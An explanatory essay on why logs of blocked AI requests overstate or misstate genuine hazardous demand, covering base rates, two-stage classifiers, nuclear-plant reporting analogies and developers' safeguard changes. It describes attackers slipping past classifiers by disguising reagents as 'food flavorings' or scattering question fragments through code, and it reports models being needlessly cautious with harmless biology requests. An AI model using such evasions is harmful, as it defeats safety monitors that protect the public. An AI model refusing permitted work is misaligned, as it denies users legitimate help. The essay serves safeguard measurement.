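# Why counts of blocked AI requests are not counts of genuine hazardous demands

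## What does a block log record, and what is a genuine hazardous demand?

Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use safeguards to withhold help with a limited set of dangerous tasks, such as developing a biological weapon or writing malware. A safeguard can refuse a request, stop an answer partway, or hand the request to a less capable model. Each of these events is a block, and the company's systems record it in a block log.

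Risk assessors would like to get the demand rate and the failure probability from a block log. A demand is, roughly, an occasion on which a safeguard ought to act. The demand rate is the number of demands per unit of time, and the failure probability is the share of demands on which the safeguard fails to act. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of failures in a month or a year. Counting blocks gives neither number, because the log mixes real attempts to do harm with harmless requests blocked by mistake, requests from curious people and testers, and repeated tries by one person. It also omits dangerous requests that got through.

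### How a request becomes a log entry

If someone asks Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for a dangerous laboratory method, the model may decline because Anthropic trained it to. Alternatively, a classifier, which is a program that scores text for signs of forbidden content, may stop the exchange. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, written for programmers who build on one of the Claude models, distinguishes these cases but notes that both return the same stop reason, the field that tells a customer's software why the output ended. Only another field, which names a policy category, shows which classifier was responsible. A tally of stop reasons therefore counts both cases together. It can also miss refusals, because a model that declines in ordinary prose and finishes its turn normally may leave a record that looks like any completed answer. Anthropic's *handle streaming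 refusals*, an older page for programmers, lists three ways the company's interface handles refusals, only one of which is a classifier stopping an answer.

The classifiers usually work in two stages, to save money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes as it writes, monitors every exchange with almost no extra computation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a small language model that scores the answer together with the request. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the second classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

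The two stages produce very different counts. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month, from 1 December 2025, as a shadow deployment, which scored live traffic without changing what users saw. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05% of queries. On ten million requests, that makes 550,000 escalations and 5,000 blocks, or 110 escalations for every block. A reader told that a developer "flagged" some number of requests therefore needs to know which stage flagged them. Cunningham and colleagues use "flag rate" for the share of queries refused at the end. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work for a wider public, presents the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries rather than on all queries.

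An early flag also means different things at different developers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, pairs a probe with a language model that takes more compute to run and is needed only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. OpenAI's first tier, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, picks out content related to biology and passes it on for closer inspection. A student's question about cell division could be flagged there without any human or machine having classed it as suspicious.

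If the final verdict goes against a request, the request is blocked, and the user gets either a refusal or a fallback, which is an answer from a less capable model. The response that Anthropic returns to its customers' software gives a public view of what is recorded. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, it contains the stop reason, the model, the amount of text that went in and came out, and the policy category. The named categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other harms. The category can also be empty, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent. Two of the named categories have little to do with weapons or break-ins. The one on competing models enforces Anthropic's commercial terms, and a request to see the model's reasoning can come from a harmless line in a customer's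 own software. A total over all categories therefore mixes unlike things, even if every individual verdict was right.

No field in that response records whether the request was dangerous or what the requester wanted. The category gives the classifier's policy area, and Anthropic notes that benign work can trigger the cyber, biology and competing-models categories as well as the general one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can cause a fallback.

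One request does not always make one entry. A customer can name up to three fallback models, each of which may also decline, and Anthropic's record keeps every attempt, so a single request can produce four refusals. But once a conversation has fallen back, the system can send its later turns straight to the less capable model for about an hour, and those turns carry no new mark of a fallback because no model declined them. A person who keeps asking for the same forbidden content during that hour may add one block to the log or several, depending on routing. When an answer is streamed, meaning it arrives piece by piece, the log may also record a block that came after the user had already received part of the text.

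The remaining outcome is a miss, in which every stage lets a dangerous request pass and no block is recorded. If the developer keeps ordinary traffic at all, the exchange is stored unmarked among millions of other answered requests. Attackers deliberately disguise some of these exchanges. In tests of an earlier generation of classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that some attackers had told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. Others had scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it.

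### The terms, and an invented month

Two facts about each request matter here, and the log contains only one of them. A hazardous request is a request for content that the developer wants the safeguard to withhold, whoever sends it and for whatever reason. Every other request is harmless. Whether a request is hazardous is a fact about the request. Whether the system blocked it is a fact about the safeguard. Together they allow four outcomes:

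| | Safeguard blocks it | Safeguard allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous request** | Correct block | Miss |
| **Harmless request** | False positive | Ordinary answer |

Four ratios summarize the counts in the cells. Prevalence is the share of all requests that are hazardous. Recall is the share of hazardous requests that the safeguard blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocks that stopped a hazardous request. Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both have correct blocks as the numerator, but recall divides them by all hazardous requests, including the misses, while precision divides them by all blocks, including the false positives. A safeguard can have excellent recall and poor precision, and often will when hazardous requests are rare.

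None of these terms depends on motive. A novelist who asks how a nerve agent is made sends a hazardous request, just as a would-be poisoner does. Measuring how often a safeguard keeps a dangerous person from getting real help requires a narrower term. A genuine hazardous demand is an occasion on which a malicious actor would have got hazardous help if the safeguard had failed.

In that definition, "malicious actor" excludes novelists and paid testers. "Occasion" allows twenty tries by one person to count as a single event. A campaign here means all tries by one actor, or by one group acting together, towards the same hazardous end. "Would have got hazardous help" describes something that did not happen, and it is a stricter condition than it looks, because the tricks that get a request past a classifier can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of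 advanced science questions, which it answered with 74.2% accuracy when they asked plainly. When they disguised the questions using two methods that attackers had used, accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3%. An attacker who gets a badly garbled request past the classifier may receive wrong instructions, and it is debatable whether that was an occasion for real help.

The following log is invented, so that we know every fact and can test any method of counting against it. Its numbers are not evidence of how often real requests are malicious. The log covers one month of 10,000,000 requests to one safeguarded model.

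| Who sent the requests (invented data) | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious actors: 20 people, 20 tries each | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Curious users and testers | 600 | 590 | 10 |
| **All hazardous requests** | **1,000** | **950** | **50** |
| **Harmless requests** | **9,999,000** | **5,000** | **9,994,000** |
| **All requests** | **10,000,000** | **5,950** | **9,994,050** |

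Of the 20 malicious actors, 8 got a total of 40 requests past the safeguard, and the other 12 got none through. For simplicity, each blocked request here makes exactly one log entry, although chains of fallback models can cause double entries.

In this month prevalence is 1,000 in 10,000,000, or 0.01%. Recall is 950 in 1,000, or 95%. The false positive rate is 5,000 in 9,999,000, or about 0.05%. Precision is 950 in 5,950, or about 16%. The safeguard blocks just under 0.06% of all requests, close to the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic, so the invented total is at least realistic.

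A developer who has only this log can fill in just the bottom row, which shows 10,000,000 requests and 5,950 blocks. Every number above it depends on facts about the requests and their senders that no system recorded. Many other combinations of numbers would produce the same bottom row. If there were a tenth as many hazardous requests, 100 in total, and the systems blocked 95 of them and made 5,855 false positives, the log would still show 5,950 blocks.

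### Valid and invalid signals in reactors and chemical plants

Operators of nuclear and chemical plants have long had to decide which activations of a safety system count, and some of their rules address this problem. An American reactor has systems that start automatically in an emergency, such as the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down, and the emergency core cooling system, which sends coolant into it. Each start is called an "actuation". NUREG-1022, the reporting guidance of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains in its 2013 revision which actuations an operator has to report and how to classify them.

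The guidance classifies an actuation by what caused it. An actuation is valid if it came from a valid signal or from an operator's deliberate decision to start the system, and a signal is valid if actual conditions in the plant met the requirements for starting. Every other actuation is invalid. Real overpressure and a faulty sensor can start the same pump in the same way, so someone who records only that the pump ran cannot tell which one started it. The NRC applies similar reasoning to floods and storms. Piling up sandbags as a precaution, when nobody expects high water, does not show that the plant was under threat.

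The reporting rule, *Licensee event report system* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), excludes actuations that were part of a preplanned test or operating sequence. It also excludes an invalid actuation if the system was properly out of service at the time or had already done its job. Other invalid actuations of the listed systems must still be reported because, according to the NRC's guidance, safety systems should work when called upon and should not be called upon often or without need. Operators label these needless actuations in their reports, so an analyst can separate them from the necessary ones.

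For a preplanned test to be exempt from reporting, a written procedure has to state beforehand that the actuation will occur. The control room then knows about the signal before it arrives. If the system does something outside the plan, the operator should report the event. The nearest counterpart for an AI developer would be a list of its own test accounts, drawn up before testing starts.

The guidance also closely parallels the two-stage classifier. Reactor systems often have several sensor channels and start only when enough of them agree. One channel going off alone is not an actuation and needs no report, much as a probe that escalates an exchange has not blocked it. But if one channel goes off when plant conditions required the whole system to start, the NRC wants a report because the system failed to start.

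A block log has no equivalent of that last requirement. Under the notification rules in force in 2013, an operator had to call the NRC about any event that led, or should have led, to a discharge of emergency coolant on a valid signal. The guidance gives the example of a valid signal that arrives when the operator has locked all the cooling pumps, which is reportable even though no water flows. NRC staff have since proposed to drop this notification, in a rule change that the NRC expected to take effect in 2026. The same principle appears outside that rule. NRC's *November 20, 2013 ROP Public Meeting Handout* (2013), a discussion paper that disclaims any official position, tentatively concludes that a system actuation report is due whenever unplanned plant conditions should have started a system but did not. The handout also quotes the agency's explanation of an earlier rule change, which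 was that consistent reports help in estimating how reliable the equipment is. That estimate requires reports of failed starts as well as successful ones.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), a body of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, publishes guidance on which near misses a chemical plant should count. Its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) includes calls on a mechanical shutdown system "by a valid signal whether or not the device actually responds". For example, a plant should count a demand when the pressure reaches a relief valve's set pressure, even if the valve stays shut. The CCPS also warns that indicators of this kind are too specific to one facility for comparisons between companies. This warning applies at least as strongly to block counts from two AI developers with different classifiers and different customers.

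Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, define a spurious activation as one that occurs without a demand. They trace some of these activations to two kinds of false demand. In the first, a fire detector misidentifies reflected sunlight as a fire. In the second, it correctly detects the flame of a welding torch, but nobody needs protection from that flame. A false positive resembles the sunlight case. A hazardous request from a tester is more like the welding torch, because it contains forbidden content but poses no real danger. Whether it should count as a demand depends on the purpose of the count.

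All of these rules define a demand by the state of the world, not by the reaction of the safety system. High pressure is a demand on the relief valve whether the valve opens or sticks. Applied to the invented log, this means that a count of demands for hazardous content has to include the 50 misses and exclude the 5,000 false positives, which gives 1,000. The 5,950 entries in the log show how often the safeguard reacted.

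The comparison with a pressure valve weakens when someone has to establish whether a hazardous demand occurred. A gauge that shares no parts with the valve can record the pressure in a vessel whether or not the valve opens. After a failure, an engineer can check the gauge's record, see that the pressure passed the limit, and enter one demand and one failure. Conversations have no such independent measurement. A reviewer deciding whether a request was hazardous must work from much the same text that the classifier scored, so a disguise that fooled one may also fool the other. People also rephrase requests after a block, which has no equivalent in a pressure vessel.

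A competent reviewer with enough time can usually judge what a request asks for. The sender's purpose is harder to judge, because a toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same sentence. Anthropic says that it is building account trust signals into its safeguards, and a developer can look at an account's history or ask for proof of employment, but these provide only circumstantial evidence of purpose. In the invented log, a patient reviewer who read all ten million requests might find nearly all of the 1,000 hazardous ones, but could not reliably tell which 400 came from malicious actors.

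## How many blocks are false alarms?

In the invented month, 5,000 of the 5,950 blocks stopped harmless requests, so a block was about five times as likely to be a mistake as a correct catch. Yet the safeguard wrongly blocked only one in 2,000 harmless requests and caught 95% of the hazardous ones. Most blocks were false alarms because there were about 10,000 harmless requests for every hazardous one, so even a low error rate produced more false alarms than there were hazardous requests.

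Prevalence, recall and the false positive rate are enough to calculate precision. Call them p, r and f, and suppose that N requests arrive. Of these, N × p are hazardous, and the safeguard blocks a share r of them, which makes N × p × r correct blocks. The other N × (1 − p) requests are harmless, and the safeguard blocks a share f of them, which makes N × (1 − p) × f false positives. Dividing the correct blocks by all blocks gives precision, and N cancels out because it appears in every term:

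precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

For the invented month, p is 0.0001, r is 0.95 and f is about 0.0005. The formula gives 0.000095 divided by 0.000595, or 16%, which matches 950 out of 5,950. Because N cancels, a service with ten times the traffic and the same three rates would have the same precision.

The table below changes one rate at a time and keeps the other two as they were.

| Change to the invented month | Correct blocks | False positives | Precision |
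|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| Recall falls to 50% | 500 | 5,000 | 9% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 17% |
| False positive rate rises to 0.38% | 950 | 37,996 | 2.4% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.005% | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| Prevalence falls to 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Prevalence rises to 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |

Recall makes little difference to precision. Even a safeguard that caught every hazardous request would have a precision of only 17%, because perfect recall adds just 50 correct blocks and removes none of the 5,000 mistakes. The false positive rate and prevalence matter much more. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises precision by almost as much as making hazardous requests ten times as common. As a rule of thumb, most blocks are false alarms whenever the false positive rate is higher than prevalence multiplied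 by recall. In the invented month, the false positive rate is 0.05%, while prevalence multiplied by recall is 0.0095%.

### Why an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while forgetting how rare the thing it detects is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this idea to computer security, crediting earlier work by Matthews for the approach. He begins with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, though most people guess that illness is almost certain. In a population of a million, 100 people have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people.

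An intrusion detection system searches computer activity records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million records a day, 20 of which contain traces of two attempted intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share drops to 58%. But if it raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even with perfect detection. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to detect intrusions does.

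He assumed two intrusions a day, noting that figures for real attempts were difficult to get and that one or two a day did not seem unreasonable. Anyone who applies the argument to AI safeguards must also guess the prevalence of hazardous requests until someone measures it. The argument shows only what follows if that prevalence is low.

Axelsson also worried about the people who respond to alarms. Drawing on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, he expected most people to lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. This concern applies less to AI safeguards, which stop an answer whether or not anybody is paying attention, so lost faith matters only where people review the blocked conversations. A reviewer has to read about six blocked conversations to find one hazardous request at a precision of 16%, and more than fifty at 1.9%.

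Calling a classifier "accurate" can make the fallacy harder to notice. The invented safeguard gives the right verdict on 99.95% of all requests. A safeguard that never blocked anything would be right on 99.99%, because it would be wrong only about the 1,000 hazardous requests. Overall accuracy is therefore a nearly useless measure of a safeguard against rare events.

Before the classifier gives a verdict, the odds that a request is hazardous are 1 to 9,999. A block multiplies those odds by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate, about 1,900 here. A block is therefore very strong evidence by ordinary standards, but it raises the odds only to about 1 to 5, or one hazardous request for every five false alarms.

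Two-stage systems ease this problem because the first stage raises the share of hazardous requests among those that reach the second. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If a probe sent on the same share in the invented month, including every hazardous request, the second classifier would see 1,000 hazardous requests among 550,000, or one in 550 instead of one in 10,000. A count of first-stage flags would therefore be a very poor guide to danger, since fewer than 0.2% of them would involve a hazardous request.

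### What Anthropic's refusal rates measure

Anthropic has published refusal rates on live traffic for two generations of its classifiers. The reported rate was 0.38% for the first generation (Sharma and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) and 0.05% for the second (Cunningham and colleagues). The later paper sets the two figures side by side, but they come from quite different measurements.

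Sharma and colleagues built several versions. They invited outside testers to attack a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it unusable. An improved version with the same coverage had what they called a false positive rate of about 1.74% on requests from real users. The 0.38% figure is for another version, which screened only for content about chemical weapons.

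Anthropic researchers compared refusals with and without the classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's 2025 summary of the paper, so the sample was too small to show that the classifiers caused any extra refusals.

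The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is a poor measure of progress. The 0.05% is a share of queries, while the 0.38% is a share of conversations, each of which can contain many queries. The 0.05% also counts everything the classifiers would have refused, including what the model would have refused on its own. And the second-generation system guards against the wider set of weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new system with their own implementation of the previous generation, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system refused 0.05%, about a third less. This is a closer comparison than the one in Anthropic's public summary, which reports an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Two intermediate designs in the same paper refused even less traffic than the final system, 0.038% and 0.036%, but they cost more to run and attackers found serious weaknesses in them more often.

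Both headline rates combine correct blocks with false positives, because the share of traffic that a safeguard blocks is p × r + (1 − p) × f. If the safeguard is more likely to block a hazardous request than a harmless one, the false positive rate cannot be higher than this overall share. The 0.05% is therefore an upper limit on the false positive rate of the second-generation classifiers during the month of the test. The 0.38% is a much rougher limit on the false positives that the first-generation classifiers added, because the sample was small. Both figures leave out harmless requests that the model itself declined, although a block log includes them.

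An upper limit on the false positive rate is not enough to calculate precision, the share of blocks that are correct. A block rate of 0.05% on ten million requests means 5,000 blocks. If 950 of them were correct, precision would be 19% and the false positive rate would be about 0.04%. Precision would be zero if none were correct, and 100% if all were, with a false positive rate of zero. The published figure is consistent with all of these cases. When Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, it in effect treats all the blocks as mistakes.

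That simplification was reasonable for the older figure. At the invented prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain an average of 0.5 hazardous ones, so nearly all of the 19 extra refusals would have been false positives. With the newer classifiers, almost a fifth of the blocks could be correct at the same prevalence. As classifiers improve, correct blocks make up more of the total, so the overall refusal rate becomes a worse substitute for the false positive rate.

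### Why precision on a test set does not carry over

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives precision figures, measured on test sets, for safeguards on a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs. The first-stage biology classifier had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 on examples chosen to represent production traffic, with synthetic labels. This means about 74% of the content it flagged was about biology, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that content was dangerous.

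The second stage is a reasoning model that looks for content that could help someone make a biological weapon, including detailed help with research that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Its precision was 0.647 and its recall 0.838. Biology experts labelled every example in this test by hand, so the labels are more trustworthy than synthetic ones. But OpenAI deliberately chose difficult examples. Some were successful jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were on the border between high-risk and low-risk research. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, repeats these results because the company reused the monitors and did not test them again.

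Precision depends on prevalence, which is chosen by whoever builds the test set, so a test result does not show that about 65% of OpenAI's live biology blocks were correct. On a test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 typical harmless requests, the invented safeguard would block 950 hazardous requests and, on average, 0.5 harmless ones, for a precision above 99.9%. With the same error rates, its precision on the invented month's traffic is 16%.

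OpenAI's test also differs from live traffic because the harmless examples in a difficult test set are harder to classify than ordinary questions. The card does not give the proportion of hazardous examples, but if it was half, the published recall and precision would imply that the monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. It would presumably make far fewer mistakes on students' questions about cell division. Live traffic probably has a smaller share of hazardous requests than the test set, which reduces precision, and easier harmless requests, which increases it. The test results do not show which effect is larger.

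A classifier's refusal rate can change from one set of conversations to another. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted two of their systems to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. A false positive rate from a public dataset is therefore only a rough guide to the rate on a developer's own service, and two classifiers with the same rate on the dataset can differ by nearly a factor of two in use.

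Reviewing actual blocks would directly show how many are false alarms, by measuring live precision, the share of blocks that are correct. OpenAI's two cards and the main results of Anthropic's two papers don't include a measured figure, though one may have been published elsewhere. OpenAI says that automated systems and human reviewers, working with experts on biological threats, examine conversations to find users who should lose access. Those reviewers could help produce a figure, but neither card reports how many blocks they judged to be correct.

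The cards contain some evidence that the safeguards can be too strict. In tests of ChatGPT agent, 16 people with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, 25 of which described cases where the model seemed needlessly cautious in a safe conversation about biology. These submissions confirm that such errors happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the testers were trying to break the system and chose which conversations to submit.

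### Are false alarms now too rare to matter?

A modern classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05% would wrongly block someone who sends 100 harmless requests a month about once every 20 months. That is far better than a prototype that refused 44% of traffic, and a developer who wants to know whether its safeguard annoys customers can be fairly satisfied.

The user's experience depends on the share of harmless requests that are blocked, but someone who wants to know what the blocks contain needs the share of blocks that are false positives. In the invented month, the same 5,000 mistakes are 0.05% of harmless requests and 84% of blocks. A reader who took all 5,950 blocks for hazardous requests would overstate the true number, 1,000, almost sixfold.

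False alarm rates also differ between users. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false positives was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. A working chemist may therefore see many more wrongful blocks than the average user. It is also harder to remove false alarms from a log by topic, since they tend to be about the same subjects as the real hazards.

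The objection would be stronger if false positive rates kept falling. For 90% of the blocks in the invented month to be correct, the safeguard could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 95,000, a rate roughly 47 times lower than its present one. If hazardous requests were ten times rarer, the rate would have to be ten times lower still. But for a common kind of misuse, today's classifiers may already be good enough. If one request in 100 were hazardous, 95% of the invented safeguard's blocks would be correct at its present error rates.

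Whether false alarms are negligible in a particular log depends on prevalence, the share of requests that are genuinely hazardous, which is one of the things people hope to learn from the log. A developer that knows its recall and false positive rate can estimate prevalence from the number of blocks, but it must first measure those two rates on labelled requests.

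## Why can the number of blocks change when the number of dangerous requests does not?

Recall and the false positive rate are partly design choices. A developer can change both by retraining a classifier or moving the score at which it blocks, and the number of blocks then changes even if people send the same requests. Anthropic changed the safeguards on its Fable models several times in the summer of 2026 and announced each change, so outsiders can follow what happened.

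### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company feared that it would help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block almost all biology queries at launch and hand them to a less capable model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It expected many false positives, but the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while its researchers refined the classifier. Across all subjects, the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

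Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). For more than two weeks, users could not send requests, so the number of blocks was zero.

When Fable 5 became available again, it had a new cyber classifier. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same and judged the work to be routine defence, but still trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Cyber blocks per request therefore probably rose in July, even if attackers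 changed nothing.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from forbidden content, to spell out exemptions for harmless uses in much more detail, and had then produced new training data from those rules. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework should now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still cause a fallback.

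Biology fallbacks fell sharply in the second week of August because the classifier stopped blocking most of the harmless questions. The announcement gives no reason to think that fewer people were asking dangerous ones, so a chart of fallbacks would be misleading as a measure of dangerous interest in biology. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content (research with both peaceful and harmful uses), but the announcement gives no recall figure for either version, so the number of misses may have changed too.

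The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks. If biology accounts for a share b of a product's fallbacks and nothing else changes, total fallbacks fall by 0.85 × b. Suppose biology causes 80% of fallbacks on a chat service and 10% on a coding tool. The total would fall by 68% on the chat service but only 8.5% on the coding tool, where the drop could be mistaken for ordinary monthly variation.

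The change did not happen everywhere at once. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the update to 6 August on the company's own apps and developer platform, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. For a time, the same question to the same model could cause a fallback through one seller and get an ordinary answer through another. The update's effect on live traffic may also have differed from the test result, because biologists who had given up on Fable 5 in June had a reason to try it again.

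Fable 5.1, released in September, has cyber safeguards that block 60% fewer false positives, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that improvement comes from a policy change that lets users ask the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. The safeguard was previously meant to stop requests to find vulnerabilities, so by the definition used here they were hazardous before the change and are harmless now. Comparing the number of hazardous requests before and after September would therefore require applying one policy to both periods, even if a reviewer had labelled every request perfectly.

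### How the safety margin determines the total

A safety margin is a band of requests that a developer blocks even though it believes they are probably harmless. If all requests to a model were lined up from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, a classifier would make most of its mistakes near the boundary between what it allows and what it blocks. If the developer moves that boundary well into the harmless requests, most of the mistakes involve harmless requests, and the classifier allows fewer harmful ones.

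Anthropic's second reason for the margin is that many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour is often one the developer blocked just as a precaution. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this group. The company made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any prior launch.

Anthropic calls blocks inside the margin false positives, which fits the definition used here. But unlike the fire detector that mistakes sunlight for a fire, the classifier is working as designed when it makes these blocks. A high count of them reflects how cautious the developer chose to be, and the developer can reverse that choice in an afternoon if it only has to move a threshold.

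The invented month shows the size of the effect. In the table, the total stays at 10,000,000 requests while the safeguard's settings change. The last row also doubles the number of hazardous requests.

| Invented setting | Hazardous requests | Correct blocks | False positives | Total blocks | Misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wide margin: recall 99%, false positive rate 0.5% | 1,000 | 990 | 49,995 | 50,985 | 10 |
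| Original month: recall 95%, false positive rate 0.05% | 1,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 5,950 | 50 |
| Narrow margin: recall 94%, false positive rate 0.01% | 1,000 | 940 | 1,000 | 1,940 | 60 |
| Narrow margin, twice the hazardous requests | 2,000 | 1,880 | 1,000 | 2,880 | 120 |

In the first three rows, the same people send the same 1,000 hazardous requests, but the total number of blocks ranges from 1,940 to 50,985. Correct blocks hardly change, so almost all of the difference comes from blocked harmless requests.

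If a developer switched from the wide margin to the narrow one while hazardous requests doubled, its blocks would fall by 94%, but the number of hazardous requests it let through would rise from 10 to 120. Someone who treated blocks as a measure of danger would wrongly report a large improvement that month.

### Codex, and the difference between flagging a request and flagging an account

OpenAI introduced a similar system for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Classifiers screen for suspicious cyber activity and reroute high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* predicts that this will affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledges that the system may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5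 February, warned that developers might be affected "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". Early counts from such a system therefore depend partly on how far this calibration has progressed.

A week later, a Codex subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, that the model had suddenly become slower and seemed different. The user turned on logging and found a record naming GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. Later in the thread, someone who had already gone through OpenAI's identity check complained of the same thing. These are users' reports, and the record shows only which model answered, so a software fault, an oversensitive classifier and a request that really resembled an attack would all have left the same record. An analyst who found a cluster of reroutings in OpenAI's data from that week would have to rule out the first two causes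 before treating it as a wave of attempted hacking.

The number of blocks also depends on whether a system applies its checks to whole accounts or to individual requests. OpenAI described its checks as applying to accounts and planned to apply most of them to individual requests instead. Suppose a programmer sends 300 requests in a day, three of which look suspicious. The log gains up to 300 entries if a flag on the account reroutes everything the programmer sends, but only three if the system judges each request separately. Switching to separate checks could therefore cut this programmer's count a hundredfold even if the requests stayed the same.

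Verified access also lowers the count. Users who lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex can regain it by proving their identity, after which their requests should mostly stop being rerouted. Many of these users are presumably security professionals with legitimate reasons to ask. As more of them verify, fewer harmless requests are logged, and the mix of users in the log differs from that of a few months earlier.

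### Sessions, retries and the mix of work

The figure of less than 5% of sessions for Fable 5 looks alarming beside the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's second-generation classifiers would have refused in December 2025. Taken at face value, it could mean a hundredfold increase. But a session can contain many requests, and one fallback is enough to put the whole session in the 5%. The conversion is:

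share of requests blocked = share of sessions affected × blocks per affected session ÷ average requests per session

Suppose an average session has 20 requests and 5% of sessions contain a block. If each affected session has one block, 0.25% of requests are blocked; if each has ten, 2.5% are. The same share of sessions can therefore correspond to request rates that differ tenfold, and a developer that switched from reporting one unit to the other could appear to have had a sudden rise or fall in dangerous requests.

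The number of blocks in an affected session depends partly on the product's design. In the Claude apps, later questions may add none, because the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. If the user does switch back, the original request is still part of the conversation, and Anthropic warns that it can trigger the classifier again, which produces a second block from old text. Users can also turn automatic switching off. The app then pauses the conversation after a block and invites them to edit the message and try again.

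Software can repeat requests automatically. On 12 February 2026 a faulty update made part of ChatGPT's servers reject requests for about 20 minutes, and OpenAI (2026) noted that retries temporarily increased traffic. That incident involved service errors rather than blocks, and programs may handle the two differently. On Anthropic's interface for programmers, a refusal arrives with the code that normally marks a successful reply, so a program that retries only after error codes won't resend the request. A program that retries whenever it lacks a usable answer may send the same blocked request repeatedly. When people deliberately rephrase a blocked request, there is a separate problem of deciding what counts as one attempt.

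The classifiers also scan files, search results and stored memory, so the count can grow when a product gives the model more to read. If a company connects its document archive to Claude and one old report in it describes a piece of malware, every question that retrieves that report might trigger a fallback, even if the employee is asking about something quite different.

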